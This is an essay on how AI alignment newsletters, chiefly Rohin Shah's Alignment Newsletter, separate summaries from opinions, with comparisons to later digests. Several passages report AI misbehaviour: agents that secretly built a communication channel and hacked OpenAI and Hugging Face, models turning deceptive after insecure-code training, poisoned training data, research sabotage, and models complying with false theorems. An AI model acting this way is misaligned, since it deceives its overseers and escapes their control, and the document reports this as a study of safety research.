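# The summary-then-opinion format in AI alignment newsletters

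## The Alignment Newsletter and how its entries were built

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Rohin Shah started it as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. He sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018, and the last, number 173, came out in July 2022. Each entry covered one piece of work, usually a paper or a blog post. It began with a summary, limited to claims the work's authors would agree with. Often a separately labeled opinion followed, in which the entry's writer gave personal views, whether or not the authors shared them. The summaries were not simply neutral, because Shah usually left out claims he thought were wrong, as he explained in a 2021 editorial policy.

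A short entry in *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (2018) shows the format. Shah first summarizes Christiano's view in "Implicit extortion", a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in three sentences. An explicit extortionist threatens to harm you unless you comply. An implicit extortionist makes no threat but harms you every time you fail to do what he wants, so that over time you learn to do it. This seems particularly hard to deal with, because you may not know that it is happening. Shah then gives his own view under the label "My opinion". He thinks the problem sounds hard, but he isn't sure that anyone needs to solve it. If you can detect the extortion, you can take steps against it, so only a very capable adversary could succeed, and perhaps there won't be any such adversaries.

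The title and authors came before the summary and opinion, and some entries ended with prerequisites or a "Read more" line. Many items lacked a summary, an opinion, or both. In the same issue, Evolved Policy Gradients, a paper on a reinforcement learning method, has a summary but no opinion, and nine other works have only a title and a name.

Each issue opened with highlights, the entries Shah thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read. The other entries followed, grouped by category, from agent foundations to AI policy. Readers therefore saw Shah's judgement in the choice of highlights before they reached any text labelled "opinion".

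### A reading list inside CHAI

Shah began his PhD in program synthesis, the study of how to get computers to write programs. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he became convinced that safe AI was important and moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley at the start of his fourth year. He had worked on AI safety for about half a year when the newsletter went public.

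According to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), the newsletter began when someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that the members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah volunteered to do all of it, since he already had a system for this and was summarising papers for his own notes. To save people more time, he added a quick summary and some advice on who should read the paper. By the fourth internal email he couldn't summarise every link, so he began to send some without a summary. He opened the list to the public after a little under two months. The first issue went to two addresses, his own and a test recipient's. The announcement brought in 139 more subscribers before the second issue.

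The Alignment Newsletter used the summary-then-opinion format almost from the start. The entries of 9 April have two parts, but the second is labelled "Should you read it?" Sometimes Shah answers the question, and sometimes he admits that he doesn't know enough about the subject to say. He also sometimes uses the space to judge the field, as when he concludes from a competition in attacking and defending image classifiers that the prospects for defence look bleak. One week later the label had become "My opinion", though reading advice still appeared under it for a while.

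In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah regrets not studying other newsletters first, especially Import AI, a digest of AI news and research. He thinks he might then have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries immediately, instead of gradually adopting them over a couple of months. The early issues roughly match that timeline for opinions, if it starts with the first email inside CHAI in about February 2018, but detailed summaries took longer.

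### Summaries that could replace the paper

At first, the summaries were meant to help researchers decide whether to open a paper. In the first issue, Shah covered a list of specification gaming examples (cases where an algorithm follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose) in one sentence, though he used four to explain how a data poisoning attack works. By late September 2018, he was writing five paragraphs about a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot fool a neural network, explaining each trick that made the proofs faster. The summaries had clearly become more detailed. Shah noticed the change too, but wrote in 2019 that he didn't know exactly why it had happened.

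By then he had a new goal for the longer summaries. They should tell researchers enough to skip the paper unless they wanted to study it in depth, and be more useful to read than its abstract, introduction and conclusion. In 2021 he named the two styles. An "advertisement" states the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to go further. An "explanation" also conveys the key insights behind the results, spells out jargon and adds examples. He had moved steadily towards explanations, and on some topics he had given a whole issue to one piece of work.

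Shah covered fewer articles per issue in 2021 than in 2019 because his summaries had grown longer, even though more alignment research was coming out. His views had also settled, and he now chose articles partly by how well they fitted his understanding of alignment. He warned readers not to treat inclusion as an evaluation of anyone's work, and said that other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set.

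### The spreadsheet and the script

Shah preferred to describe himself as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers who "incidentally also sends out a changelog of the spreadsheet every week". He thought readers wrongly saw him as someone who summarised papers every week. He had built a private version of the spreadsheet before the first public issue, as a database of his own reading.

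Each row of the spreadsheet holds one work. The columns give its category, whether it was a highlight, its title, authors, venue and year, the issue it appeared in, the summariser, the summary, the opinion, prerequisites and further reading. A script turned the new rows into the email. It also ran checks, one of which raised an error if a row had an opinion but no summary. A summary could appear without an opinion. Shah later added a tag that turned any mention of an earlier entry into a link.

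Shah used the spreadsheet of past entries a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of a paper he had read long before. He suggested that others search it for a title before deciding whether to read the paper, or go through a category when they needed a literature review. It held little from before 2018. It also had little on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, because Shah found good work in that area hard to understand.

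### Other writers and a new label

When Shah sent out *Alignment Newsletter #23* on 10 September 2018, he was still writing every opinion himself, under the label "My opinion". That month the researcher Richard Ngo volunteered to write summaries. Dan Hendrycks, like Shah a Berkeley PhD student, joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. Shah added a "Summarizer" column to the spreadsheet and changed a few lines of code, and tags such as "summarized by Richard" began to appear.

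In issue 25, later in September, the label "My opinion" still appeared above Ngo's views as well as Shah's, and in one passage "I" refers to Ngo and "Rohin" to Shah. By 15 October, in *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), the labels had become "Rohin's opinion", "Richard's opinion" and "Dan H's opinion", probably because of the confusion in issue 25. The spreadsheet column kept the heading "My opinion" regardless of who wrote the text.

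Even with two helpers, Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles by August 2019, and the newsletter was coming out every other week. In his *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), he explained that other work now seemed more important, that he learned less from reading papers than he used to, and that there were more papers to read. He also wrote that he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and had become worse at reading a post from its author's perspective. Unless he put in a lot of effort, he expected to do worse than before at an Ideological Turing Test, a test of whether someone can state an opponent's view well enough to pass as a person who holds it. This bore directly on his summaries, which were supposed to satisfy the authors. He hoped that more writers would bring a wider range of opinions.

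Applicants had to write a sample summary and opinion, ideally on one of six listed articles, which Shah thought would take one to four hours. He wanted people likely to contribute at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month, though he relaxed this for specialists in topics the newsletter seldom covered. He also sought a publisher to assemble, proofread and send each issue. Recruiting went quickly. By late September the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all with the option of being paid, and Georg Arndt as publisher, according to CHAI's notice *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

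Weekly issues resumed, but by April 2021 Shah was again producing most of the content. Of the nine other people who could in theory contribute, over half had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah still considered the recruitment a success, because new people had been easier to train than he expected and most had written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped. He chose not to replace them because the newsletter had come to be about his own views.

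When he joined DeepMind in late 2020, he told subscribers that anyone who had been taking his summaries of CHAI's work with a grain of salt should now do the same for DeepMind's. He used the word "summaries", so the warning was not limited to his opinions.

### Readers and hours

Shah sent each issue by email and also posted it on Twitter, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. When the Alignment Forum officially launched, Shah described it in *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018) as an attempt to create a single online hub for alignment researchers. Only members can post on the forum, but all their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can respond.

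The mailing list grew mostly by word of mouth. An early exception came in July 2018, when a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favourite newsletters brought in 112 subscribers in one week. The table compares the figures Shah gave in 2019 and 2021. The clicks per issue are calculated from his percentages.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
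| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

The number of people who opened an issue doubled, while the number who clicked a link hardly changed. Shah suggested that readers might have begun to rely on the summaries instead of the papers. He also suggested that early subscribers may have lost interest without unsubscribing, and that issues with fewer items have fewer links to click. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed. Growth then slowed, and the EA Forum wiki page *Alignment Newsletter* listed a little over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022.

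Shah didn't really know who his subscribers were. In 2019 he estimated that technical and policy researchers in AI safety made up 100 to 200 of them. When he looked up 25 names at random, the largest group was six researchers with no publicly visible interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find five of the others. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, he got a comment on the content only about once every three or four weeks.

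Within the field, though, Shah believed that nearly everyone read the newsletter, which raised the risk of an information cascade. Researchers might pick up a belief from the newsletter, find that all their colleagues shared it, and take the agreement as evidence, even though none of them had checked it. Shah wasn't very worried, because he thought each issue held too much material for any idea to catch on except the big ones he repeated often. The clearest of these was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that picture was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. Still, the risk was one of his reasons for keeping strong criticism out of public view. The script could build two versions of an issue, and the harshest comments went only into the one for CHAI.

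Each issue took about 15 hours of Shah's time, and another two to five from Ngo and Hendrycks. Over the first year he put in 700 to 800 hours. Much of that was reading he would have done anyway, and he estimated the extra at 300 to 400 hours, about as much as he had spent on two research projects, including their papers and talks. The extra time had grown from four or five hours a week at the start to between eight and ten, because he no longer wanted to read so many papers for his own sake. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth the time, though he wrote that it would not have been if its only benefit had been to his and CHAI's reputation.

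### The end of the newsletter

In 2022 the newsletter stopped appearing for a few months. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast released the audio edition of issue 172, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), on 5 July. Shah opened the issue with an apology, saying that he had been very busy and had also grown a bit tired of writing the newsletter and lacked motivation. He meant to start again but wouldn't promise a weekly schedule. The issue was mostly a list of jobs, prizes and other notices whose deadlines hadn't yet passed.

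Issue 173 followed, dated 21 July in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* listing. It returned to the old form, with a highlight on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. No issue has appeared since. Shah's LessWrong index, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), stops at 173, as did MyPodcastData's episode list in 2026. In 2019 he had planned a more orderly exit, writing for three months after deciding to stop. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

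## What went into the summary and what into the opinion

In 2021 a couple of readers told Shah in a survey that he should clarify his editorial policy, and he did so in issue 149. The policy had gradually changed since 2018, so he described his current practice and didn't promise to keep to it.

### The rule and its exception

Under the policy, Shah included in a summary only what the authors would agree with, and he usually left out claims he thought were wrong. If such a claim was a central point of the article, he kept it and typically stated his disagreement in the opinion. He sometimes omitted the disagreement, for instance because he had raised it in an earlier issue or it would take too long to explain. He often let the authors comment on both the summary and the opinion, and found that they were usually happy overall but had a few specific nitpicks.

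A summary can omit half of a paper's argument and still contain only sentences its authors agree with. When a claim is missing from an entry, a reader can't tell whether the authors never made it, Shah cut it for length, or he thought it was false. Similarly, if Shah's opinion doesn't dispute a central claim in the summary, he may have agreed with it or disputed it in an earlier issue.

An example of the exception is the entry on "Alignment as Translation", a post by the researcher John Wentworth, in an earlier issue of the Alignment Newsletter. Wentworth thinks the central problem of alignment is translating between human concepts and the possibly very alien concepts of an AI system. Shah reports this in the summary as what "the author believes", then says in the opinion that he doubts it. If bad translation were the main source of risk, he would start with something like an off switch,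 but he thinks such solutions fail because the AI is optimising for something.

The rule didn't separate facts from judgements. In the same issue, Shah covers a competition to train agents to find a diamond in Minecraft. He reports in the summary that a team using only human demonstrations came second, and that teams using only reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) came eighth and ninth. The scores of the second and eighth teams, 42.41 and 8.25 points, appear only in the opinion, where he uses them to make his own point about how far behind reinforcement learning was.

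### The entry on low-stakes alignment

Issue 149 also has an entry on Christiano's post *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). Researchers often split alignment into an outer part, finding a good objective for an AI system, and an inner part, making sure the system robustly pursues it. Christiano wanted to make the outer part more precise by studying situations in which no small set of decisions matters much, so people can correct an AI system by retraining it before it does anything irreversible. The table sorts the main statements in Shah's entry.

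| Statement | Part of the entry | Christiano's position |
|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment don't divide the problem cleanly | Summary | He argues this |
| With low stakes, retraining deals with distributional shift (new situations that differ from the training data) | Summary | His main claim |
| The low-stakes assumption won't hold in practice | Summary | He implies it |
| If training fails to find the best model, aligned and unaligned models will probably suffer equally | Summary | He argues this |
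| An existential catastrophe is still possible | Summary | He calls such situations "very risky" |
| The assumption is a good way to ignore distributional shift for now | Opinion | He would probably agree |
| An assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI system | Opinion | Not in his post, but he agreed in a comment |

The summary passes the test. It includes some material that isn't in Christiano's post, such as a series of questions about how good a reward function has to be, but those questions explain a complaint he makes there. Shah wrote most of the summary without "Christiano argues" or "he thinks". When he writes that a training failure "will probably" affect both kinds of model, readers can tell that the estimate is Christiano's only because the sentence is in the summary.

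Shah left out the whole formal argument. Christiano imagines an AI system that makes *T* decisions in a row. The best and worst choices at any step differ in value by at most ρ, and people can retrain the system on what has just happened after a delay of *k* decisions. The goal is for the system to do almost as well as an aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most the order of ρ*k*√*T*. Four times as many decisions would double this limit, so the allowed average loss per decision shrinks over time.

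Christiano argues that a good objective is enough to reach this goal. He first breaks the total shortfall into one loss per decision, each measured as if the system were aligned from the next step onwards. He then uses a known result about gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments. Gradient descent keeps the sum of such losses within the limit if the function it minimises is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The functions for neural networks aren't convex, so he gives informal reasons to expect a similar result.

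The newsletter also leaves out Christiano's reasons for starting with this half of the problem. One is that a good objective probably requires something like knowing what the model knows, which would also help to catch a model that behaves treacherously. Shah probably left out the formal argument just because it was too long, but a reader can't tell whether he left out the reasons to save space or because he disagreed with them.

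Before the issue went out, Shah posted a draft of both parts as a comment under the post. Christiano, who wrote the post, replied that the summary sounded accurate, and it appeared almost word for word. Shah's own opinion changed much more in response to Christiano's comments. In the draft, Shah wrote that he liked the assumption mainly because it matched his intuitions about how to divide up alignment. He thought other subproblems were about as clean, such as assuming that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano objected that this alternative was unclear, because there are several reasonable ways to extend a reward function from the training examples to new situations. He also preferred an assumption about the problem to one about the solution, because a researcher then can't design an algorithm that works only by exploiting something unrealistic in the assumption.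 Shah said that this had been only a vague intuition for him before. He cut the remark about his intuitions and made this point his main reason for liking the assumption.

### Authors who corrected a summary

In November 2021 Shah drafted an entry on a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He emailed it to both men to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them, noting that a conversation is a lot harder to summarise accurately than a paper. The emails appear in a discussion log between Shah and Yudkowsky and go well beyond minor corrections.

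Yudkowsky objected first to the words "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised other things for someone else. Shah had written that we should expect a catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals of an AI system's plans. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't how he saw the problem and that the wording ruled out a large part of the possible solutions. He suggested writing that we should expect a catastrophe "by default". Ngo didn't like the term "narrow AI", because he was also talking about fairly general systems that fall short of world-destroying intelligence. He also rejected a sentence in which Shah had him say that narrow AI could save the world but couldn't destroy it.

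Shah made all these changes before publishing the entry in issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter (2022). He also corrected his summary of Yudkowsky's response to Ngo's suggestion that fairly safe AI systems might do alignment research for us. In the draft, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky considered this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". Shah explained that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles we could get. In the published summary, Yudkowsky answers that any system that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous.

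By then Shah had been writing summaries for more than three and a half years, and his draft still contained several statements that the two men wouldn't accept. This fits his 2019 comment about getting worse at Ideological Turing Tests, but it isn't evidence that he had become worse, since there is no similar record of his early drafts and a debate was an unusually hard case. The exchange does show how much it could matter to have authors check a summary. Shah often offered them the chance, but not always, so some summaries went out with only his own guess about what the authors would accept.

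The next entry in issue 171 covers a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether AI progress will be sudden or smooth. Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he left out the parts where they tried to answer each other and listed five ideas behind one view and four behind the other. In the opinion he writes that the ideas seem quite compatible, that he believes all of them "to at least some degree", and that he isn't sure either man would strongly disagree with any of them. The summary follows the rule, but a reader would learn little from it about where the two men disagreed. Shah says that he left parts out, which he didn't do in the entry on low-stakes alignment.

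Omissions like these matter less in the short summaries that Shah called advertisements. In one entry he names three takeaways from a set of interviews and sends readers to the post for the details. Anyone who follows the link will see whatever he left out, but people who read one of his longer explanations instead of the original would never see the claims he removed. His judgement of which claims were wrong therefore mattered more as he moved towards explanations.

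### Choosing what to cover

Shah judged every article before writing about it. According to the 2021 policy, he generally summarised only "high quality" work, meaning work with a conceptually new idea that he hadn't already sent out and decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He would usually skip a replication, though he could imagine including one if he had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way an alignment researcher might use the new knowledge.

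At first only a few subfields seemed relevant, and he tried to cover most of the good work in them. As he became excited about more areas, he could no longer keep up and relied on quick guesses about how exciting a paper would be. He still tried to cover almost every good paper that was directly about alignment. Work that didn't convince him would usually get no entry, so readers wouldn't see his objections to it.

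The highlights weren't a ranking by quality. A paper with all the practical tricks for learning from human feedback could be excellent and very important, he wrote, but he probably wouldn't highlight it, because many researchers don't work on such systems. He did highlight the editorial policy itself in issue 149, though he didn't think it would have much impact, because he wanted readers to know what they were and weren't getting.

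Some people treated the highlights as a picture of the field. One critic argued that alignment research drew on too narrow a range of philosophical ideas, and based this partly on the work highlighted in the newsletter. Shah replied that the highlights were what he thought alignment researchers should read, and that they depended heavily on what he found important and what he did and didn't understand. He accepted them as a fair guide to what the alignment community thinks about, but expected them to make the community look more parochial than it was. He added that much of what Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who founded CHAI, thinks is important wouldn't be in the newsletter. The critic agreed, and found more of the desired variety in the list of publications from CHAI, where the newsletter began.

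### The case for opinions

Shah called opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter" in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. He thought many papers and blog posts are written more to impress than to convey facts. Even honest authors write about ideas they consider important, so they are biased towards positive conclusions. A researcher who didn't do the work can put the results in context and help less involved readers see how much they matter.

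In the 2021 survey, readers rated regular summaries higher than opinions, with averages of 4.27 and 3.95 out of 5. The newsletter as a whole got 4.47, more than any of its parts, probably because different readers valued different things. The survey had only 66 responses, and people in the field seem to have been more likely to answer than other readers.

Some opinions do what Shah hoped. In issue 149 he summarizes a paper on why it can be hard to retrain a robot for a new task. Suppose a robot passes a person on the right and we want it to pass on the left. If we can only nudge its path a little at a time, at some point the path will go straight through the person. The paper argues that the same thing happens in training, because gradient descent also works by small nudges. In the opinion that follows, he questions the assumption that a small change to a neural network must cause a small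 change in the robot's path. He suspects this becomes less true as networks get larger. A large network might consider both left and right before choosing, and then a small change could be enough to switch its choice.

In the issue of the Alignment Newsletter that covered the Minecraft competition, a contributor named Zach notes that an imitation learning paper didn't include an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter.

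The outsider could still have interests of his own. In that issue Shah also discusses a post on what can go wrong when two parties separately build AI agents that then have to deal with each other. In his opinion, he says he prefers the framing in a paper he co-wrote.

Shah saw a bigger problem with entries on his own work, which lacked a fresh perspective, and he knew of no easy solution. In issue 149, for example, he summarized "Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past", a paper he had co-written on inferring what people want from the state they have left the world in. An unbroken vase, for instance, suggests that they care about not breaking vases. In the summary he told readers that he was an author and called the results "promising", and the entry has no opinion section. An author would clearly agree with everything in the summary, but nobody else had judged whether the results were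 promising.

### Why strong criticism stayed out

From the beginning, Shah avoided strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He explained in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that his criticisms were often too harsh or based on a misunderstanding. If he had a negative impression of a paper, he was about 90% confident that he would think better of it after talking to the authors. He expected the same of anyone who summarises research, because authors don't write down many of their intuitions about why their approach will be useful. He also worried about information cascades and didn't want to alienate people.

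The 90% is an estimate, not a count of actual conversations. An opinion that improves may still be negative. Shah's own case for opinions also gives a reason for caution, since he considers the authors who would change his mind biased towards their work. The improvement may come partly from what they know and partly from their enthusiasm.

Shah accepted that his policy had drawbacks. Because he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or to give a wrong impression. The policy also limited how much he disagreed with others, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress. This worried him less, because the progress didn't have to happen in the newsletter, and he could disagree more strongly on the Alignment Forum, by email or in person. He thought he probably had fewer readers because of the policy, since arguments are more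 fun to read than dry summaries, but he didn't know whether that was bad.

CHAI's private version kept the strong critiques, so Shah's colleagues there could read objections that other subscribers, and perhaps the papers' authors, never saw. The public entry didn't mention that anything had been left out. If Shah thought a minor claim in a paper was badly wrong, he would usually cut the claim from the summary and might keep the objection for CHAI. When he did both, public readers learned of neither the claim nor the objection.

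The script rejected any opinion without a summary, so Shah had to describe the work in terms its authors should accept before he could publish his opinion of it. When a summary had no opinion, he might have had nothing to add, or his view might have been too harsh for the public version.

Shah's policy of avoiding strong negative opinions may also have led readers to send him fewer corrections. In the retrospective he wondered why he got so few comments. One reader replied that the policy seemed sensible to him for a newsletter, but that it made him less likely to feel an urgent need to correct something.

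## How other AI safety newsletters handle description and judgement

Few other AI safety newsletters have put the writer's views in a separate, labelled section. The closest match to Shah's format is a series of paper roundups that the alignment researcher Quintin Pope began posting on LessWrong in September 2022, soon after the Alignment Newsletter stopped. The digests still appearing in 2026 either have a section on why an item matters or don't label the writer's views.

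### Copied abstracts with an opinion

Pope began his first roundup by contrasting it with the Alignment Newsletter. He planned to spend little effort on summaries and just link each paper, copy its abstract and perhaps add some thoughts, which he hoped would let him publish weekly. The first roundup covers ten papers, and a paragraph labelled "My opinion" follows every abstract. This format resembles that of the Alignment Newsletter, where Shah used the same label in 2018, but Pope mentioned that newsletter only to explain what he would do differently.

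A copied abstract automatically meets Shah's standard for summaries, since the authors wrote it. It also keeps any spin they put on their results, which only the opinion can correct. One of the ten papers is about ROME, a method for changing individual facts that a language model has stored. Its abstract reports that the edits carry over to related cases without disturbing other facts. Pope's opinion was at least as enthusiastic. He thought many people underestimated the paper's significance, and he called its evaluations very thorough. A reader then commented that popular claims about the editing results seemed overblown, and that the edits were probably not robust to synonyms. Pope's reply was more careful than his roundup. He agreed that the editing method wasn't directly that useful, and valued it more as evidence that the authors had correctly worked out how the model's layers store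 facts.

Some of Pope's opinions only give a short summary of the paper. Under a paper that applied tests from cognitive psychology to GPT-3, he writes that it measures some abilities relevant to alignment, and doesn't say whether the tests are any good. Others add something the abstract lacks, such as a note that one paper contradicts earlier work on how neural networks learn. The earlier work argued that training finds much the same solutions as trying random networks until one fits the data, while the new paper argues that training finds rare solutions that work much better on new data.

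Copying abstracts saved Pope a lot of writing, but he kept up regular roundups for only about a month. He posted the fourth on 10 October 2022 and the fifth in July 2023.

### Summaries without a labelled opinion

From 2022, a writer supported by the think tank Rethink Priorities published weekly summaries of the top posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Posts needed a minimum karma, a score based on readers' votes, and the writer raised the minimum when an issue covered two weeks. This took much of the selection out of the writer's hands, but it gave more attention to posts that were already popular, so it offered little protection against information cascades. One entry from February 2023 relays a Financial Times report that Google had invested $300 million in the AI company Anthropic. The series paused later that year, after about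 eight months, when its writer took another job.

Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, made weekly ML Safety Updates, which began as videos of four to six minutes. Its team thought that existing newsletters were either biased towards specific topics or out of date, and invited complaints from anyone who felt misrepresented. In the update of 20 October 2022, Apart's writers summarise an argument by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts that AI is not overwhelmingly likely to cause an existential catastrophe. They go through her objections to three steps in the usual argument: that superhuman AI will pursue goals, that its goals will be bad, and that it will overpower people. They then report a reply from two other researchers and give no verdict. Later in the update, in a single sentence, they write that a LessWrong author called Porby expects artificial general intelligence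 within 20 years "with convincing arguments". They include no reply to Porby, and the word "convincing" is the only sign of their own opinion.

Under Shah's rule, a summary could still have called the arguments convincing, since Porby presumably agrees that they are. Shah could likewise call results "promising" in a summary of a paper he had co-written. A rule based on what authors would accept excludes criticism much more reliably than it excludes praise.

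The same kind of praise appears in The Guardrail, a weekly digest that picked ten papers out of 681 in one February 2026 issue. Each entry is one sentence long. One calls a new test of long-term planning "challenging and insightful", which leaves little room to explain how the test works.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, writes its *AI Safety Newsletter* for people with no technical background. The newsletter has no opinion label. Paragraphs usually open with a bold sentence that gives the main point and often contains the judgement. One item in issue 74 (2026) covers a CAIS paper on "AI betrayal", which argues that adversaries will try to turn AI systems against the people who use them, and that this threat could deter reckless development. One bold sentence reads "Developers cannot reliably defend against AI betrayal." The reasons given are that developers need too much training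 data to catch every poisoned sample and that their software is too complicated to secure fully. The paragraph doesn't attribute the claim to the paper, and the item includes no objections to it.

In the same issue's item on Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, the criticism comes from other people. Some commentators note that the encyclical doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, and another thinks it "dodges" hard questions. The newsletter's writers chose which commentators to quote, though they don't say whether they agree with them.

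In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cover a public statement criticising Anthropic, released the day before the company's shares went on sale. They disclose that CAIS led the statement. They also write that it "highlighted" Anthropic's risk-taking and "points out" what the company has done. Both verbs imply that the criticism is correct, whereas "argued" would have left that open. The Alignment Newsletter had labelled Hendrycks's views as opinion.

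### "Why this matters"

Shah named Import AI and ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on AI in China, as examples of newsletters with a lot of opinion. Import AI, written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is older than the Alignment Newsletter, so it can't be an imitation. Clark usually describes a piece of research and then comments on it under the heading "Why this matters".

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, used this form for Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of whether AI models can work out what a scene implies but doesn't show. The test has 522 questions about images and short videos. For example, a model might be shown a bookcase and asked whether more books would fit. People scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The two most common mistakes were missing a detail that decided the answer and misidentifying a person, object or role. In the headline, Clark presents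 the results as evidence that AI models lack intuitive visual reasoning. Under "Why this matters", he says it is more interesting how well general language models now do on tasks that many people expected to need quite different systems.

The separation works well here because a reader who has just seen the two scores can decide whether 53.6% is impressive or poor, and can tell that the second reading is Clark's. But his heading, "Why this matters", assumes that the item matters. It would be an awkward place to doubt that anyone needed to solve a problem, as Shah did in his opinion on implicit extortion in the Alignment Newsletter.

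Clark also gives his views outside that part of an entry. *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) describes how hundreds of AI agents secretly built a communication system on OpenAI's infrastructure and then hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The headline calls the agents' communication and selflessness the "scariest part". In the line below it, before describing the incident, Clark writes that he has become much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines.

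In *Import AI 477*, published in October, Clark (2026) described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it, and said he was trying to be clear about his own culpability. Shah gave subscribers a similar warning when he joined DeepMind, but also told them which summaries to be careful with.

The ML Safety Newsletter has moved towards a form like Clark's. Hendrycks started it in 2021 to bring safety research to mainstream machine learning researchers, and its early entries had no separate section for evaluation. In one, he reports that repeatedly retraining a model on examples that had fooled it brought sharply diminishing returns, and in the next sentence he suggests that this is an impractical route to human-level reliability. By 2026, when Alice Blair was writing the newsletter, each main item had a one-sentence summary, a description and a section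 headed "Why This Matters".

Issue 20 opens with an entry on the Center for AI Safety's own research, *AI Wellbeing*, and then covers two tests of whether AI models push back against false claims. For the first, researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT made theorems from recent papers subtly false and told each model to try to prove them. A model got two points for saying that a theorem was wrong, one for correcting it without saying so and none for attempting a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.5%, and 71% when the researchers asked it to "prove or disprove" the statements. The second test consists of nonsense questions, such as how a restaurant's new linen supplier will affect its béchamel sauce.

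Under "Why This Matters", the newsletter explains that the tests measure honesty in independent ways and that institutions will need AI systems that correct mistaken instructions. It doesn't return to the jump from 18.5% to 71%. One possible explanation is that the model could often tell that a theorem was false but did what it was told, in which case the first test measures obedience as well as honesty. The description includes the numbers needed to raise this doubt, but readers have to think of it themselves.

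In the opening entry, the Center's staff alone ran the study, described it and explained why it mattered. Shah, by contrast, left out the opinion when he covered his own paper in issue 149.

### A verdict in the last paragraph

Johannes Gasteiger's monthly *AI Safety at the Frontier* is probably the digest active in 2026 that is most like the Alignment Newsletter in the order of its entries. It covers mostly machine learning papers and puts a "paper of the month" first. In the February 2025 issue, this was a paper showing that a model trained to write insecure code can become hostile and deceptive in general. Entries usually give the motivation, then the findings, and end with an unlabelled paragraph of context, limitations and sometimes a verdict.

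One entry in the *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) covers research on whether AI models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data about AI. On questions about behaviour such as deception and power seeking, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%.

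Gasteiger then lists the main limits. The researchers used multiple-choice questions instead of observing behaviour, their models were small, and they trained each model only once. He also mentions the unexplained result that, after further training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI became less misaligned than the ordinary one. Still, he concludes that the core finding is "well-supported and practically relevant". "Well-supported" seems generous for an experiment that nobody had repeated, but readers can easily judge this because the limits come just before the verdict.

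It is harder to tell whose criticisms Gasteiger is reporting. In an entry on catching AI models that sabotage research, he writes that the authors acknowledge the limits he lists. In the entry on training data he writes only "the paper's main limitations", which could be the authors' or his own. Shah's labels would have made the source clearer, though a newsletter writer can also use an opinion to agree with someone else's criticism.

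### Commentary throughout

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long posts about AI news several times a week, does not separate reporting from opinion. Even the table of contents of *AI #172* mixes the two. One line reports that a German court has ruled against Google's AI Overviews. Another reports that the US government has told CAISI, its AI testing centre, to stop publishing evaluations, and adds "Oh no." A third describes a debate about jobs as "attempts to smuggle in claims" about what AI can never do, so readers see his opinion of the claims before he explains them.

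Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, starts with the verdict that Anthropic "is a frustrating company". He explains that Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problems of AI safety, but things look grim if the problems go well beyond them. He then turns to what other people have said, including a response from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This form can put each objection next to the passage it concerns, so the objection is easier to check. However, no part of the post is a complete account of someone else's view that the person could read and approve, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did with Shah's drafts.

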